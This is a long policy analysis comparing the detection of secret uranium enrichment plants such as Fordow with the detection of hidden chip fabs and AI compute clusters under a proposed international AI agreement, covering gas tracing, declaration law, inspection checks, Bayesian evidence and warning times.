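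No published study appears to have tested whether hydrogen or tin could reveal an EUV scanner from outside a building. Given the quantities involved, neither is likely to work at a distance. Tin residue might show that an empty room had once held a scanner, much as uranium traces revealed past activity at Kalaye, but nobody seems to have published a test of that either. An inspector would first have to rule out solder and the many other uses of tin in an electronics factory.

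### Tracing industrial gases across East Asia

Atmospheric scientists already trace fluorinated gases to their sources. A monitoring station records short peaks above the background level, and a computer model uses weather data to calculate where the air passed near the ground before it arrived. Scientists can then combine thousands of measurements to estimate which pattern of emissions best explains the peaks.

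Arnold and colleagues (2018) applied this method to CF4 and NF3, using measurements from Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju. They estimated that in 2015 South Korea emitted 600 ± 70 tonnes of NF3 and China emitted 4,300 ± 2,700 tonnes of CF4. They could identify areas of high emissions within South Korea because the station is so close, but they could locate emissions within China much less precisely.

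The weather models behind such studies divide the land into cells roughly 30 kilometres across, each of which could contain hundreds of factories. The real resolution is usually worse, because one or two stations cannot distinguish between neighbouring cells far from them.

Without treatment, the fab making 100,000 processors a year would release about 0.2 tonnes of CF4, less than a ten-thousandth of the uncertainty in the estimate for China. A commercial fab processing 25,000 wafers a month would release about 19 tonnes, still less than 1 percent of that uncertainty. A single fab would therefore not show up in these estimates, though a new national industry might.

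CF4 is also hard to trace to a fab because aluminium smelting emits much more of it. An and colleagues (2024) found that China's CF4 emissions rose from 4,700 tonnes in 2012 to 8,300 in 2021, and attributed substantial emissions from the thinly populated west mainly to smelting. NF3 is a better sign of electronics manufacturing, though a display factory can use more of it than a small fab.

The best-known success of atmospheric tracing involved CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Countries agreed to end its production by 2010 because it destroys the ozone layer. Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that annual global emissions were nevertheless about 13,000 tonnes higher after 2012. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from the Gosan station and another on the Japanese island of Hateruma to trace a rise of about 7,000 tonnes in annual emissions to eastern China, mainly in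 and around Shandong and Hebei.

Those two provinces cover about 350,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Germany. Human investigators had to identify the factories. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level.

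The CFC-11 case is encouraging for monitoring banned gases, but a secret fab would be much harder to detect. The extra CFC-11 from eastern China was more than 30,000 times the small fab's estimated CF4 release. Hardly anyone had a legal reason to make new CFC-11, while CF4 and NF3 have many lawful users. Even with these advantages, scientists published the first evidence of the CFC-11 rise about six years after it began.

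### Why chemistry cannot identify the chip

Even if samples from a river or an exhaust stack showed that a building was a chip factory, they would reveal little about which process it used. Fabs of very different generations use fluorinated gases, hydrofluoric acid, TMAH and tungsten.

A few materials are clues to how advanced a fab's process is. Intel introduced hafnium into its transistors with its 45-nanometre process in 2007, so hafnium in a logic fab's waste would suggest that its process was not much older than that. But 28-nanometre fabs and some memory makers also use hafnium. Cobalt and ruthenium are more common in newer processes, but they are also used in batteries, catalysts and disk drives. An analyst who found all three might reasonably suspect an advanced fab but could not tell a 7-nanometre process from a 3-nanometre one.

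The amount of gas released is just as ambiguous. An advanced wafer goes through more etching and cleaning steps, so making one should release more gas. But the total also depends on the number of wafers and how well the treatment equipment works, so a small advanced fab and a larger, older one could release the same amount.

The kind of chip a fab makes is even harder to detect from samples, because changing the masks leaves the chemicals nearly the same. Enrichment makes uranium dangerous by changing its mix of isotopes, which can be measured in a single particle. The corresponding difference between chips is the pattern on the wafer, which can't be recovered from gas or waste water.

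## Judging what a discovered plant proves

Once searchers find an undeclared plant, other governments will want to know whether its owner broke a rule by not declaring it, and what the plant was for. Inspectors can often show that a secret enrichment plant broke the rules even if they don't know its purpose. No international rule requires a state to report a fab, so a case against a secret fab would have to be based on its purpose, which is much harder to prove.

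### When Iran had to declare Fordow

In its letter of 21 September 2009, Iran described Fordow as a pilot plant that would enrich uranium to at most 5 percent, an ordinary level for reactor fuel. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), the IAEA said it still had questions about the plant's purpose. It nevertheless concluded that Iran had declared the plant too late, because the duty to declare is the same for civilian and military plants.

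Iran disputed the deadline for reporting a new plant. That deadline is set by Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules that accompany a state's safeguards agreement. States originally had to report a plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but in 1992 the IAEA's board changed the rule to require a report when a state decides to build one. Iran accepted the new version by letter in February 2003, but announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one.

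Iran told the inspectors that in the second half of 2007 it had set aside the Fordow site for enrichment, and that it planned to start the plant in 2011. Its letter reporting the plant was about two years late under the new version of the clause. Under the old version, the letter was nine months early if uranium was due no earlier than January 2011, because the deadline would then have been July 2010.

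Iran argued that the new version had never bound it because its parliament, the Majlis, had not ratified the change. PBS's *Has Iran Violated Its Nuclear Safeguards Obligations* (2009), which is sympathetic to this view, holds that any country may refuse to implement a treaty until its parliament ratifies it. It adds that Iran withdrew in protest when the IAEA's board sent its case to the UN Security Council, and offered to return if the board took the case back.

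The nuclear policy analyst Acton (2009) replied in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that the Majlis, Iran's parliament, had never ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either. Iran had also changed them several times as Natanz grew, again without asking parliament. This is a strong reply, because if the lack of ratification cancelled the new deadline, it would cancel the old one too. The IAEA objected that neither side can change or suspend these rules without the other's agreement.

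Iran may have broken the rule even on its own reading. Several governments told the IAEA that design work on Fordow had begun in 2006, and satellite pictures showed construction resuming that year. If Iran had already decided to put centrifuges there, it did so while it still accepted the new version of the rule.

It is less clear how serious the breach was. The agency's lawyer had considered the same question in March 2009, before Fordow became public, because Iran was withholding design information about two reactors. According to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), withholding it was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements. But the safeguards agreement requires design information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the agency had accepted the 180-day rule as meeting that requirement for about 22 years. The lawyer therefore found it difficult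 to call a return to that rule a breach of the agreement itself.

The lawyer also explained that "non-compliance" has no special definition in the agency's statute and doesn't oblige the board to do anything. The board decides how serious a violation is and whether to report it to the Security Council. In November 2009 the board passed a resolution urging Iran to clarify Fordow's purpose and history, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. The following year the Security Council decided that Iran must apply the new version of Code 3.1, as a document circulated to the UN Security Council (2011) records. FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024) reports that the agency later found Iran in violation of the same clause over a new power reactor.

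### What the law says about an unreported fab

No equivalent of Code 3.1 requires a state to declare a new fab. The fab's owner may have broken export controls by lying to a toolmaker, but that offence concerns the purchase of the tools. A state that equipped a secret fab with domestic tools, or with machines it already owned, might break no international rule.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would change this. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of every facility "determined to be producing or potentially producing AI chips". Monitoring would run from the fabrication of processors and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly to the chips' installation in a declared data centre. Wherever the body could not arrange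 adequate monitoring, AI chip production would have to stop. An unreported fab making AI chips would therefore break the agreement whatever its owner planned to do with the chips, much as an undeclared enrichment plant breaks a safeguards agreement.

Article VI would also normally let parties sell AI chips to one another, with tracking, but transferring equipment for making them would need the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. The drafters are stricter about equipment because chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a state could build up a chip industry as a party to the agreement and then withdraw. The council could also cap yearly production of AI chips.

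The draft is less clear about a fab that makes other advanced chips. It leaves trade between parties in equipment for non-AI chips unrestricted, yet much of this equipment is also used to make AI chips. The word "potentially" could bring every leading-edge fab under monitoring, or only those with some connection to AI, depending on definitions left to a future annex. Article VI also sets no deadline for a state to report a new fab. After the argument over Fordow, negotiators would be wise to add one and to say that no party can change it alone.

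### What an inspector would check

An enrichment plant has one product, and inspectors can measure how close it is to weapons material. They can weigh the cylinders and determine the enrichment of the uranium inside. Uranium enriched well above 5 percent has few civilian uses, mainly research reactors, medical isotopes and naval propulsion. Even producing low-enriched uranium is a substantial step towards a weapon.

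A leading-edge fab might be making phone processors, car chips or AI processors, and an inspector would have to combine several kinds of evidence to tell which.

| What the inspector checks | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | The finest process the fab is likely to run, and a ceiling on its output | Which chips it makes |
| Masks | The circuit the fab can print | Whether other masks exist, and how many wafers used each set |
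| Wafer records | How many wafers of each product went through which machines | Whether the operator has altered the records |
| Finished dies | The size, layout and process of the chip | How many more there are |
| Destinations | Who packages and receives the chips | Where they go after the first customer |

These checks are strongest in combination. A scanner keeps its own count of exposures, so an inspector can compare that count with the wafer records, and compare both with purchases of blank wafers. To hide a product line, the operator would have to falsify all three consistently.

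Die size is an easy early check. The processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone measures 107 square millimetres, compared with 814 for the H100. By the earlier formula for whole dies, a wafer holds about 570 of the phone processors but only about 60 H100s, a difference visible to the naked eye. But some server processors, graphics cards and network switches also use very large dies, and a manufacturer can build an AI processor from several smaller ones.

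Scher and colleagues consider finished AI chips easy to tell from other chips because they have a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. This is true of the packaged product, but chips at the fab don't have their memory attached yet, so an inspector there would have to look for the part of the die that connects to it. The matrix circuits are weaker evidence, since phone processors and driver-assistance chips have them too. Elsewhere in the same draft, Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they propose to regulate clusters by total computing power instead.

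They also draw on the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspectors to stay at the gates of certain plants, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and sometimes x-ray them. Wafers are too small for a check based on vehicle size. The 3,300 wafers needed for 100,000 H100-class processors would fit in about 130 standard carriers of 25 wafers each, and one lorry could hold them all. Inspectors would need to follow the wafers inside the fab, as Scher and colleagues recognise when they note how hard it is to judge a chip from its exterior.

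### How SMIC's 7-nanometre process came to light

Outsiders have already bought a fab's products to learn what it could do. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* in 2022 that a Bitcoin-mining chip appeared to come from a 7-nanometre process at SMIC. It called the chip the most advanced SMIC product it had seen, but was cautious about the process, saying it might lead to a "true" 7-nanometre one that also included dense memory circuits.

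The Mate 60 Pro supplied better evidence in September 2023. Within about a day of starting work on the phone, TechInsights had identified SMIC as the maker of its processor from features on the die. The analysts then measured the distances between repeated structures, such as the transistors' gates and the wires in the lowest layers. These distances were smaller than in SMIC's 14-nanometre process but larger than in the 5-nanometre chips TechInsights had examined. The analysts therefore classified the process as 7-nanometre, which SMIC had achieved without EUV scanners.

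The "7-nanometre" label was open to dispute. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, compared the Bitcoin chip with TSMC's older 10-nanometre process. Two of its three main spacings were the same as TSMC's, and the third was larger. A laboratory can measure these spacings very accurately, but specialists may still disagree about which generation they belong to. A treaty that restricted "7-nanometre fabs" would run into this problem, but specifying the spacings instead would avoid it.

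The discovery surprised the industry less than it surprised the public. Clarke pointed out in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed observers had expected it, because they had long known of designs customers had completed for the process.

SMIC's fabs were never secret, and TechInsights could examine their output because the chips were on sale. If a secret fab sent all its processors to government data centres, a laboratory couldn't buy one. It could get a sample only if someone smuggled one out or a chip turned up after resale or repair. A single sample would reveal a lot about the process but very little about yield or total production.

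### TSMC's dies inside Huawei's processors

In October 2024 TechInsights also uncovered the diversion of TSMC dies to Huawei through another customer, Sophgo. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) values the Sophgo order at roughly $500 million.

One count of the dies is lower than three million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei now held them all. Sophgo denies involvement and says it gave TSMC evidence of this, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. In August 2026 the committee's chairman still called a $1 billion penalty for TSMC "potential".

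An inspector at TSMC during those years would have found nothing undeclared. The fab was well known, the scanners were on ASML's list, and the wafers had a paying customer. The masks would have shown a large AI processor, which is a normal product to design. Only the chips' stated destination was false, and the fab's records listed the destination the customer had given. TSMC has since warned that it can't guarantee its chips stay out of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee*.

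The case also shows that a surplus of chips does not prove there is a hidden fab. An analyst who counted Huawei's AI processors in 2024 and subtracted everything SMIC could have made would have found a large gap and might have looked for a secret plant in China, but the missing dies came from Taiwan.

Timing can also mislead. A year after the affair became public, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several newer Huawei processors, along with an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The dies probably came from Huawei's stockpile, so finding them did not show that TSMC was still supplying the company.

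The American government responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It requires chipmakers and packaging companies to presume that any chip made with a 14/16-nanometre process or better is a restricted AI chip, unless an exception applies. Not knowing what a chip is for no longer excuses the exporter. But the rule's worldwide licence requirement first appeared in another regulation, which the Commerce Department stopped enforcing in May 2025. The committee's chairman has asked the department to confirm that the foundry rule still applies, and noted that TSMC and others appear to have followed it.

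### The same clue in two countries

Suppose one country has two enrichment plants and another has 50 fabs. In each country, exactly one plant is forbidden by whatever agreement is in force, and analysts have no idea which. They then receive a clue about one plant in each country, such as an informant's report. Assume that such a clue would turn up at 80 percent of forbidden plants and, by mistake or coincidence, at 4 percent of lawful ones. In both countries, the clue is 20 times as likely at a forbidden plant as at a lawful one.

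Bayes' rule combines the clue with what the analysts believed beforehand:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × 20

In the country with two enrichment plants, the odds that this building is the forbidden one start at 1 to 1 and rise to 20 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. In the country with 50 fabs, they start at 1 to 49 and rise to 20 to 49, or 29 percent. The evidence multiplies the odds by 20 in both countries, but the fab is still more likely to be lawful than forbidden, because 49 lawful fabs create many more chances for a false alarm than one lawful enrichment plant.

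| | Two enrichment plants | 50 fabs |
|---|---|---|
| No clue | 50% | 2% |
| One clue | 95% | 29% |
| Two independent clues | 99.8% | 89% |
| One clue, if there is only a 10% chance that any plant is forbidden | 51% | 4% |

To become 95 percent sure about the fab, the analysts would need evidence that is about 930 times as likely to appear at a forbidden plant as at a lawful one. A second clue as strong as the first would bring them close to that level if the two were independent. Two newspaper stories based on the same official would count as one clue.

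These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the comparison group. If an inspection of the scanners showed that only ten of the 50 fabs could make advanced processors, and the suspect was one of them, the probability after the first clue would be 69 percent instead of 29. A country with no chip industry would be much more like the enrichment example, because there would be no lawful fabs to confuse an unexplained one with.

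### Whether hiding a fab is evidence against it

The calculation so far leaves out how the analysts found the building. A deliberately hidden fab would arguably be suspicious whatever it made. Lawful chipmakers advertise for staff and customers, and a fab in a tunnel would cost more to build and run than one in an industrial park. Few owners would accept these drawbacks without a strong reason.

Suppose that half of all forbidden fabs are physically hidden but only one lawful fab in 1,000 is. Concealment is then 500 times as likely at a forbidden fab as at a lawful one. In the country with 50 fabs, finding that a fab is hidden raises the probability that it is forbidden from 2 percent to 91 percent with no other evidence, so the reply is right on these assumptions.

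Concealment is much weaker evidence when only the owner's name is hidden. Companies use fronts to get round export controls, as Huawei allegedly did, and would do so even if they made only phone chips. If one lawful fab in 20 conceals its owner, compared with half of the forbidden ones, the same calculation gives just a 17 percent chance that a fab with a hidden owner is forbidden. Governments also hide sites to protect them from attack. Iran gave this reason for Fordow, which it called a "contingency" plant that would allow enrichment to continue if someone bombed Natanz. That reason is compatible with either a civilian or a military programme.

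A duty to declare fabs would strengthen the case against a hidden one. At present, failing to report a fab is weak evidence of concealment, because hardly any owner has a reason to notify foreign governments. If every party to an agreement had to report its fabs, a lawful operator could easily avoid suspicion by declaring, so failing to declare would be much stronger evidence. The IAEA drew a similar conclusion about Iran, saying that the late declaration of Fordow reduced its confidence that Iran had no other nuclear facilities under construction. It also asked to interview the plant's designers and see the original drawings.

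### Why stronger evidence may be hard to get

Because ordinary fabs are so common, inspectors would often need close access to settle a suspicion. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why states might refuse it. They classify technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. When the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look more closely. When a technology is widely used, a close look also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. They call the combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

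In their scheme, military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology has few uses. An inspector in a centrifuge hall learns a lot about enrichment and almost nothing about the country's tanks or car industry, so states have been willing to let inspectors in. Military and civilian uses of semiconductors are also hard to distinguish, and semiconductors are used nearly everywhere. The masks and wafer records that would prove a fab innocent also contain its yields and its customers' designs, which are among its most valuable secrets. Some customers may be arms manufacturers.

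Vaynman and Volpe warn against drawing strong conclusions from the absence of chip treaties. They rated semiconductors only as an example of a technology outside their main study, which covered complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They also note that states have had little reason to limit such technologies. If governments came to fear AI as much as they fear nuclear weapons, they might accept inspections they would refuse today.

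Allied inspectors faced a similar problem in German factories after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production, and the inspectors had instructions to separate general-purpose machinery from that specially intended for war material. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both, and the inspectors often couldn't tell the difference. One company, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under cover of railway work.

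*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same framework to the data centres that train AI and places them between the extremes. They are large and conspicuous, but one cluster may serve companies, researchers and intelligence agencies. Daley proposes inspections that establish whether a state is complying while revealing as little else as possible, but admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. At a fab, counting the dies on a wafer would be such a check, because it reveals almost nothing about the circuit. An inspector could use the count to clear a line making small phone processors, but would have to ask to see the design if the dies were as large as an H100's.

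## Working out the warning time

Evidence about a hidden plant is most useful while other governments can still stop it. The time they have is the gap between two dates:

warning time = date of first meaningful output − date of detection

Responding takes up part of the warning time, because inspectors need access, allies need to agree, and sanctions or an attack need preparation. If a plant will produce its first bomb's worth of uranium in 18 months and the response takes 12, governments have six months to spare. A response that takes longer than the warning time can't prevent the first output, though it may still limit later production.

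Fordow shows how slow a response can be. Inspectors entered about a month after the plant became public, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, and the IAEA's board passed its resolution a month later. Iran still started the plant and kept enriching uranium there until it carried out a 2015 agreement with six world powers, more than six years after the plant became public. Responses have received little attention in AI proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and acknowledge that they do not specify a response.

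### The IAEA's timeliness goals

The IAEA bases its deadlines for nuclear material at known sites on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. Its safeguards glossary estimates this at 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. These estimates assume that the state already has every workshop it needs and has practised with substitute materials. They exclude the time needed for transport and for assembling the bomb.

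The agency bases its timeliness goals on these conversion times. It has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for fresh highly enriched uranium or plutonium, three months for material in used reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. Even if inspectors met the one-month goal, a well-prepared state could already have finished the metal parts. The goals govern how often inspectors check known stocks, so they set no deadline for finding an undeclared plant.

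An AI agreement would need a deadline of its own. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, aims to find hidden AI computers within two years, because their work loses value as methods improve. A training run that goes on for too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and software. The longest run worth starting is:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

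The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance for the price, software efficiency and spending. Parshall assumes that a strict agreement would slow these to 6, 50 and 3 percent. Converted to continuous rates, they add up to 0.49 a year, which gives a limit of about 740 days. Parshall puts current growth at 37 percent a year for hardware and a factor of three a year for software. Without an agreement, those two rates alone would bring the limit below nine months.

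About 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. That is the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Parshall describes the assumptions behind the 20,000 figure as generous. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, the run would need about 39,000 H100s. A secret fab could therefore make enough processors for such a run well before it had made 100,000.

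### Fordow's timeline

Fordow's start date depends on when the tunnels became an enrichment project. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) thought this might have happened after June 2006. A satellite image from 17 June 2007 already showed renewed construction. According to Inter Press Service, an American official said in 2009 that intelligence had not seen construction consistent with an enrichment plant until early that year.

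Iran sent its letter in September 2009. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran nuclear program* still described enriching uranium at Fordow as a future step in November 2011, and the IAEA confirmed in January 2012 that enrichment had begun. Outsiders therefore knew about the plant for a little over two years before it enriched anything.

Fordow never made a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, so the date it would have done so has to be estimated from the plans. Iran told inspectors it would start the plant in 2011. If it had started that January and reached the output in the archive plans, about 27 kg of uranium-235 a year, it would have had a significant quantity around the beginning of 2012. The public had about 27 months' warning of that date from the announcement. American officials had nearly three years from the construction seen in early 2009, and anyone who understood the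 June 2007 picture would have had four and a half.

North Korea was faster at Yongbyon, where it used an existing building. It reported 19 months of work on the plant. At Hecker's upper estimate of the plant's output, producing a significant quantity would have taken about eight more months, for a total of about 27 months. A state without earlier practice would probably take longer.

### How long a bomb's worth of uranium takes

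Published estimates of the enrichment time depend mostly on the starting material. Few start from natural uranium alone, because Iran has had enriched stocks for most of the period analysts have studied. One exception is Albright and colleagues' 2019 estimate that Fordow would produce less than 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. At that rate, a significant quantity would have taken nearly three years or more.

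The 2015 agreement was meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The one-year estimate assumed limits on the declared plants and a stock of no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent. That stock would contain only about 7 kg of uranium-235, so Iran would have had to get most of the uranium-235 for a bomb from natural uranium.

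Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent reduced the estimates to days. A State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran would need as little as one week. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) reported a September 2023 estimate of 12 days from the Institute for Science and International Security, which assumed that Iran would feed 40 kg of 60 percent uranium into three or four cascades of advanced centrifuges. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week."

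The same institute had already put the time at zero in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, published in 2022, when Iran had 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That stock contained slightly more than 25 kg of uranium-235, which the IAEA counts as a significant quantity even if it is not enriched further. The 12-day figure is the time needed to reach the higher enrichment that weapon designers prefer.

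The separative-work figures from earlier give a similar pattern. A plant that needs a year to make one significant quantity from natural uranium would need about 82 days starting from uranium enriched to 5 percent, 30 days from 20 percent and 8 days from 60 percent. These times are lower bounds because they leave out the time needed to rearrange the cascades and fill them with gas.

A state with enough uranium for a bomb still has to build the weapon. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in April 2022 that this work would take Iran about a year. An earlier American estimate, also of one year, assumed that Iran could do this work while enriching uranium. Reuters reported in May 2026 that American intelligence still estimated that Iran was nine months to a year from a weapon, according to i24NEWS's *Iran's nuclear timeline remains one year despite US-Israeli air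 campaign*. Counting that year as warning time would be risky, because a bomb's worth of uranium fits in a car and the workshop for building the weapon could be in almost any large building.

The one-year estimate under the 2015 agreement also left out secret plants, although the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to use one than its declared sites. The estimate was useful for negotiating limits on known centrifuges, but it did not measure how soon Iran could have obtained the material by another route.

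### From groundbreaking to a working cluster

Publicly announced fabs give an idea of how long each stage of building a secret one might take. TSMC's first plant in Phoenix is a close copy of Fab 18 in Taiwan, so the difference in their construction times shows how much the schedule depends on location and workforce.

| Project | Groundbreaking | First tools | Volume production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
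| TSMC Fab 18, first phase | January 2018 | Early 2019 | By April 2020 | 27 months |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 | About 43 months |
| Rapidus, Chitose | September 2023 | December 2024 | Planned for 2027 | About 4 years |

*Construction* took 14 to 20 months before tools began to arrive. The time needed for *tool installation* varied more. TSMC blamed part of its Arizona delay on a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, which a secret project might also face. Rapidus moved quickly, opening its pilot line four months after its EUV scanner arrived and making a working transistor three months after that.

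*Trial production* and *rising yield* take longest for a newcomer. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so engineers can see the full result of a change only a few times a year. Rapidus allowed about two years between its first working transistor and volume production. TSMC already ran the process it was bringing to Arizona, and said its yields there were comparable to those in Taiwan soon after production began.

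Once a fab works, one EUV scanner can print about 39,000 wafers a year. At that rate, even a yield of 20 percent would produce 100,000 working processor dies in less than three months. A fab that processed only the 280 wafers a month calculated earlier would need a year at a yield of 50 percent. An analyst should plan for the shorter time, because a state that had paid for the scanner would have little reason to leave it idle.

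*Packaging* and testing take perhaps two more months, and can take longer if the state has no packaging plant ready. In October 2025, a year after volume production started in Arizona, Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors made there, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

The last stage is *cluster assembly*. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to build a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia processors in a former appliance factory in Memphis. It began training an AI model 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived. A secret project would probably be slower, but it could prepare the building and power supply while the fab was still under construction.

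### Three moments of detection

The table gives the months of warning if searchers discover the plant at groundbreaking, when the main equipment arrives, or when the first product appears. The output that matters is one significant quantity for the enrichment plant and 100,000 packaged processors for the fab. The number in brackets is the months left after a one-year response. The one-year figure is an assumption, chosen to match the margin in the 2015 agreement with Iran.

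| Detection | Fordow's plan, 3 percent feed | The same hall, 60 percent feed | Fab at Fab 18's pace | Fab at Arizona's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At groundbreaking | 66 (54) | 55 (43) | 32 (20) | 48 (36) |
| When the main equipment arrives | 36 (24) | 25 (13) | 18 (6) | 28 (16) |
| When the first product appears | 12 (0) | 1 (−11) | 5 (−7) | 5 (−7) |

The Fordow columns use mid-2006 for groundbreaking, early 2009 for the equipment, and an assumed enrichment start of January 2011. The fab columns add five months to the start date of volume production, three to make the dies and two to package and test them.

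With 3 percent feed, Fordow gives more warning than either fab in the first two rows, mostly because Iran built it slowly, inside a mountain. If Iran had built it at Yongbyon's pace, detection at the start of work would have given 27 months of warning, less than for either fab. So the table doesn't show that a fab gives less warning in general. If the response takes a year, though, detecting either kind of plant only when it makes its first product is too late.

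Detection at groundbreaking would leave plenty of time, but the building alone rarely shows what it is for. Outsiders were still arguing about the Guanlan fabs after the shells were complete. A fab is more likely to be discovered when its tools arrive, which leaves 6 to 16 months after the response. Suppliers can still act at that point, for instance by refusing to install the remaining machines.

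A late discovery is less serious for a fab than for an enrichment plant. Once a state has moved a significant quantity of uranium out of the plant, destroying the plant does not get it back. The fab's first 100,000 processors are useful only while they are running, which takes about 100 megawatts. Depending on the limit set by the agreement in force, they would need between seven hours and 290 days to complete a forbidden training run. If the limit were high, other governments would have most of another year to find the cluster or cut off its power.

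### Starting early or converting an existing fab

A state that expects an agreement can start building before it signs. If it broke ground two years earlier and worked at Fab 18's pace, only eight months would remain when the agreement took effect. The tools would have been in place for ten months, so new controls on their sale would not help. Inspectors could still find the fab by comparing the state's declaration with older satellite pictures and sales records, but they would need to do this in the first few weeks.

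Companies have prepared for export controls in the same way. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Huawei stockpiled processor dies and high-bandwidth memory before American restrictions took effect. A secret fab with memory bought early would not have to wait for a memory plant.

Converting a known fab takes even less time. If the fab already makes phone processors with a suitable process, the operator needs a few weeks to get new masks and then about three months to process the wafers. The 3,300 wafers needed for 100,000 processors are about four days' output for a fab with a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month. Detecting the first dies would give only two months of warning, while the processors are packaged and tested, and no groundbreaking or unusual tool delivery would have given an earlier sign.

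Conversion can also be partial. SemiAnalysis argues that the bridge between the two SMIC buildings makes them "effectively one fab" for production, although American rules treat them separately. Tools delivered legally to one building for making older chips could then process advanced wafers from the other. Anyone watching deliveries would see the tools arrive but would have no reason to treat their arrival as the start of the warning time.

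A declared enrichment plant poses a similar problem. Iran was estimated to need a week to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, which was already less than the month that usually passes between inspectors' interim visits to a commercial plant. More frequent visits or continuous measurements can shorten detection time at both kinds of plant, but satellites cannot.

### Hiding chips that already exist

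A state that already has AI chips can skip the fab, much as a state with uranium enriched to 60 percent can skip most of the enrichment. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and judge that covertly supplying hundreds of megawatts to a distributed training run "seems feasible". Twenty such clusters would match the 100,000-processor target. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of power use per chip, each cluster would draw about 5 megawatts, which is below the level at which satellites can reliably detect data centres.

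Larger sites are easier to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects monitors to locate large data centres within days or weeks, and describes those above 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is concealing them. They also estimate that nobody can trace the owners of about a million of the world's AI chips, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

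Parshall looked for places in the United States where a large electrical load could go unnoticed. A site with 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and Parshall assumes that it could be hidden only behind a customer using at least five times as much power. About fifty industrial sites qualify, including refineries, steel mills and semiconductor fabs, and inspectors could visit all of them in a year. Smaller clusters could be hidden in far more places. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding one would take roughly as many inspections as the American workplace safety agency carries out in a year, which is about 30,000.

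The smuggling of American chips to China gives some idea of how many chips can escape an existing control system. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

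Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. For the first, it collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of these come from one American case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming investigators had found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales and got 700,000.

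The two results are reassuringly close, but they rely partly on the same reporting. The total also depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Before any discount for false allegations, the alleged 300,000 would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators have found 80 percent of the smuggling, and 3 million if they have found 10 percent. Epoch AI says the evidence is not enough to determine which rate is closer.

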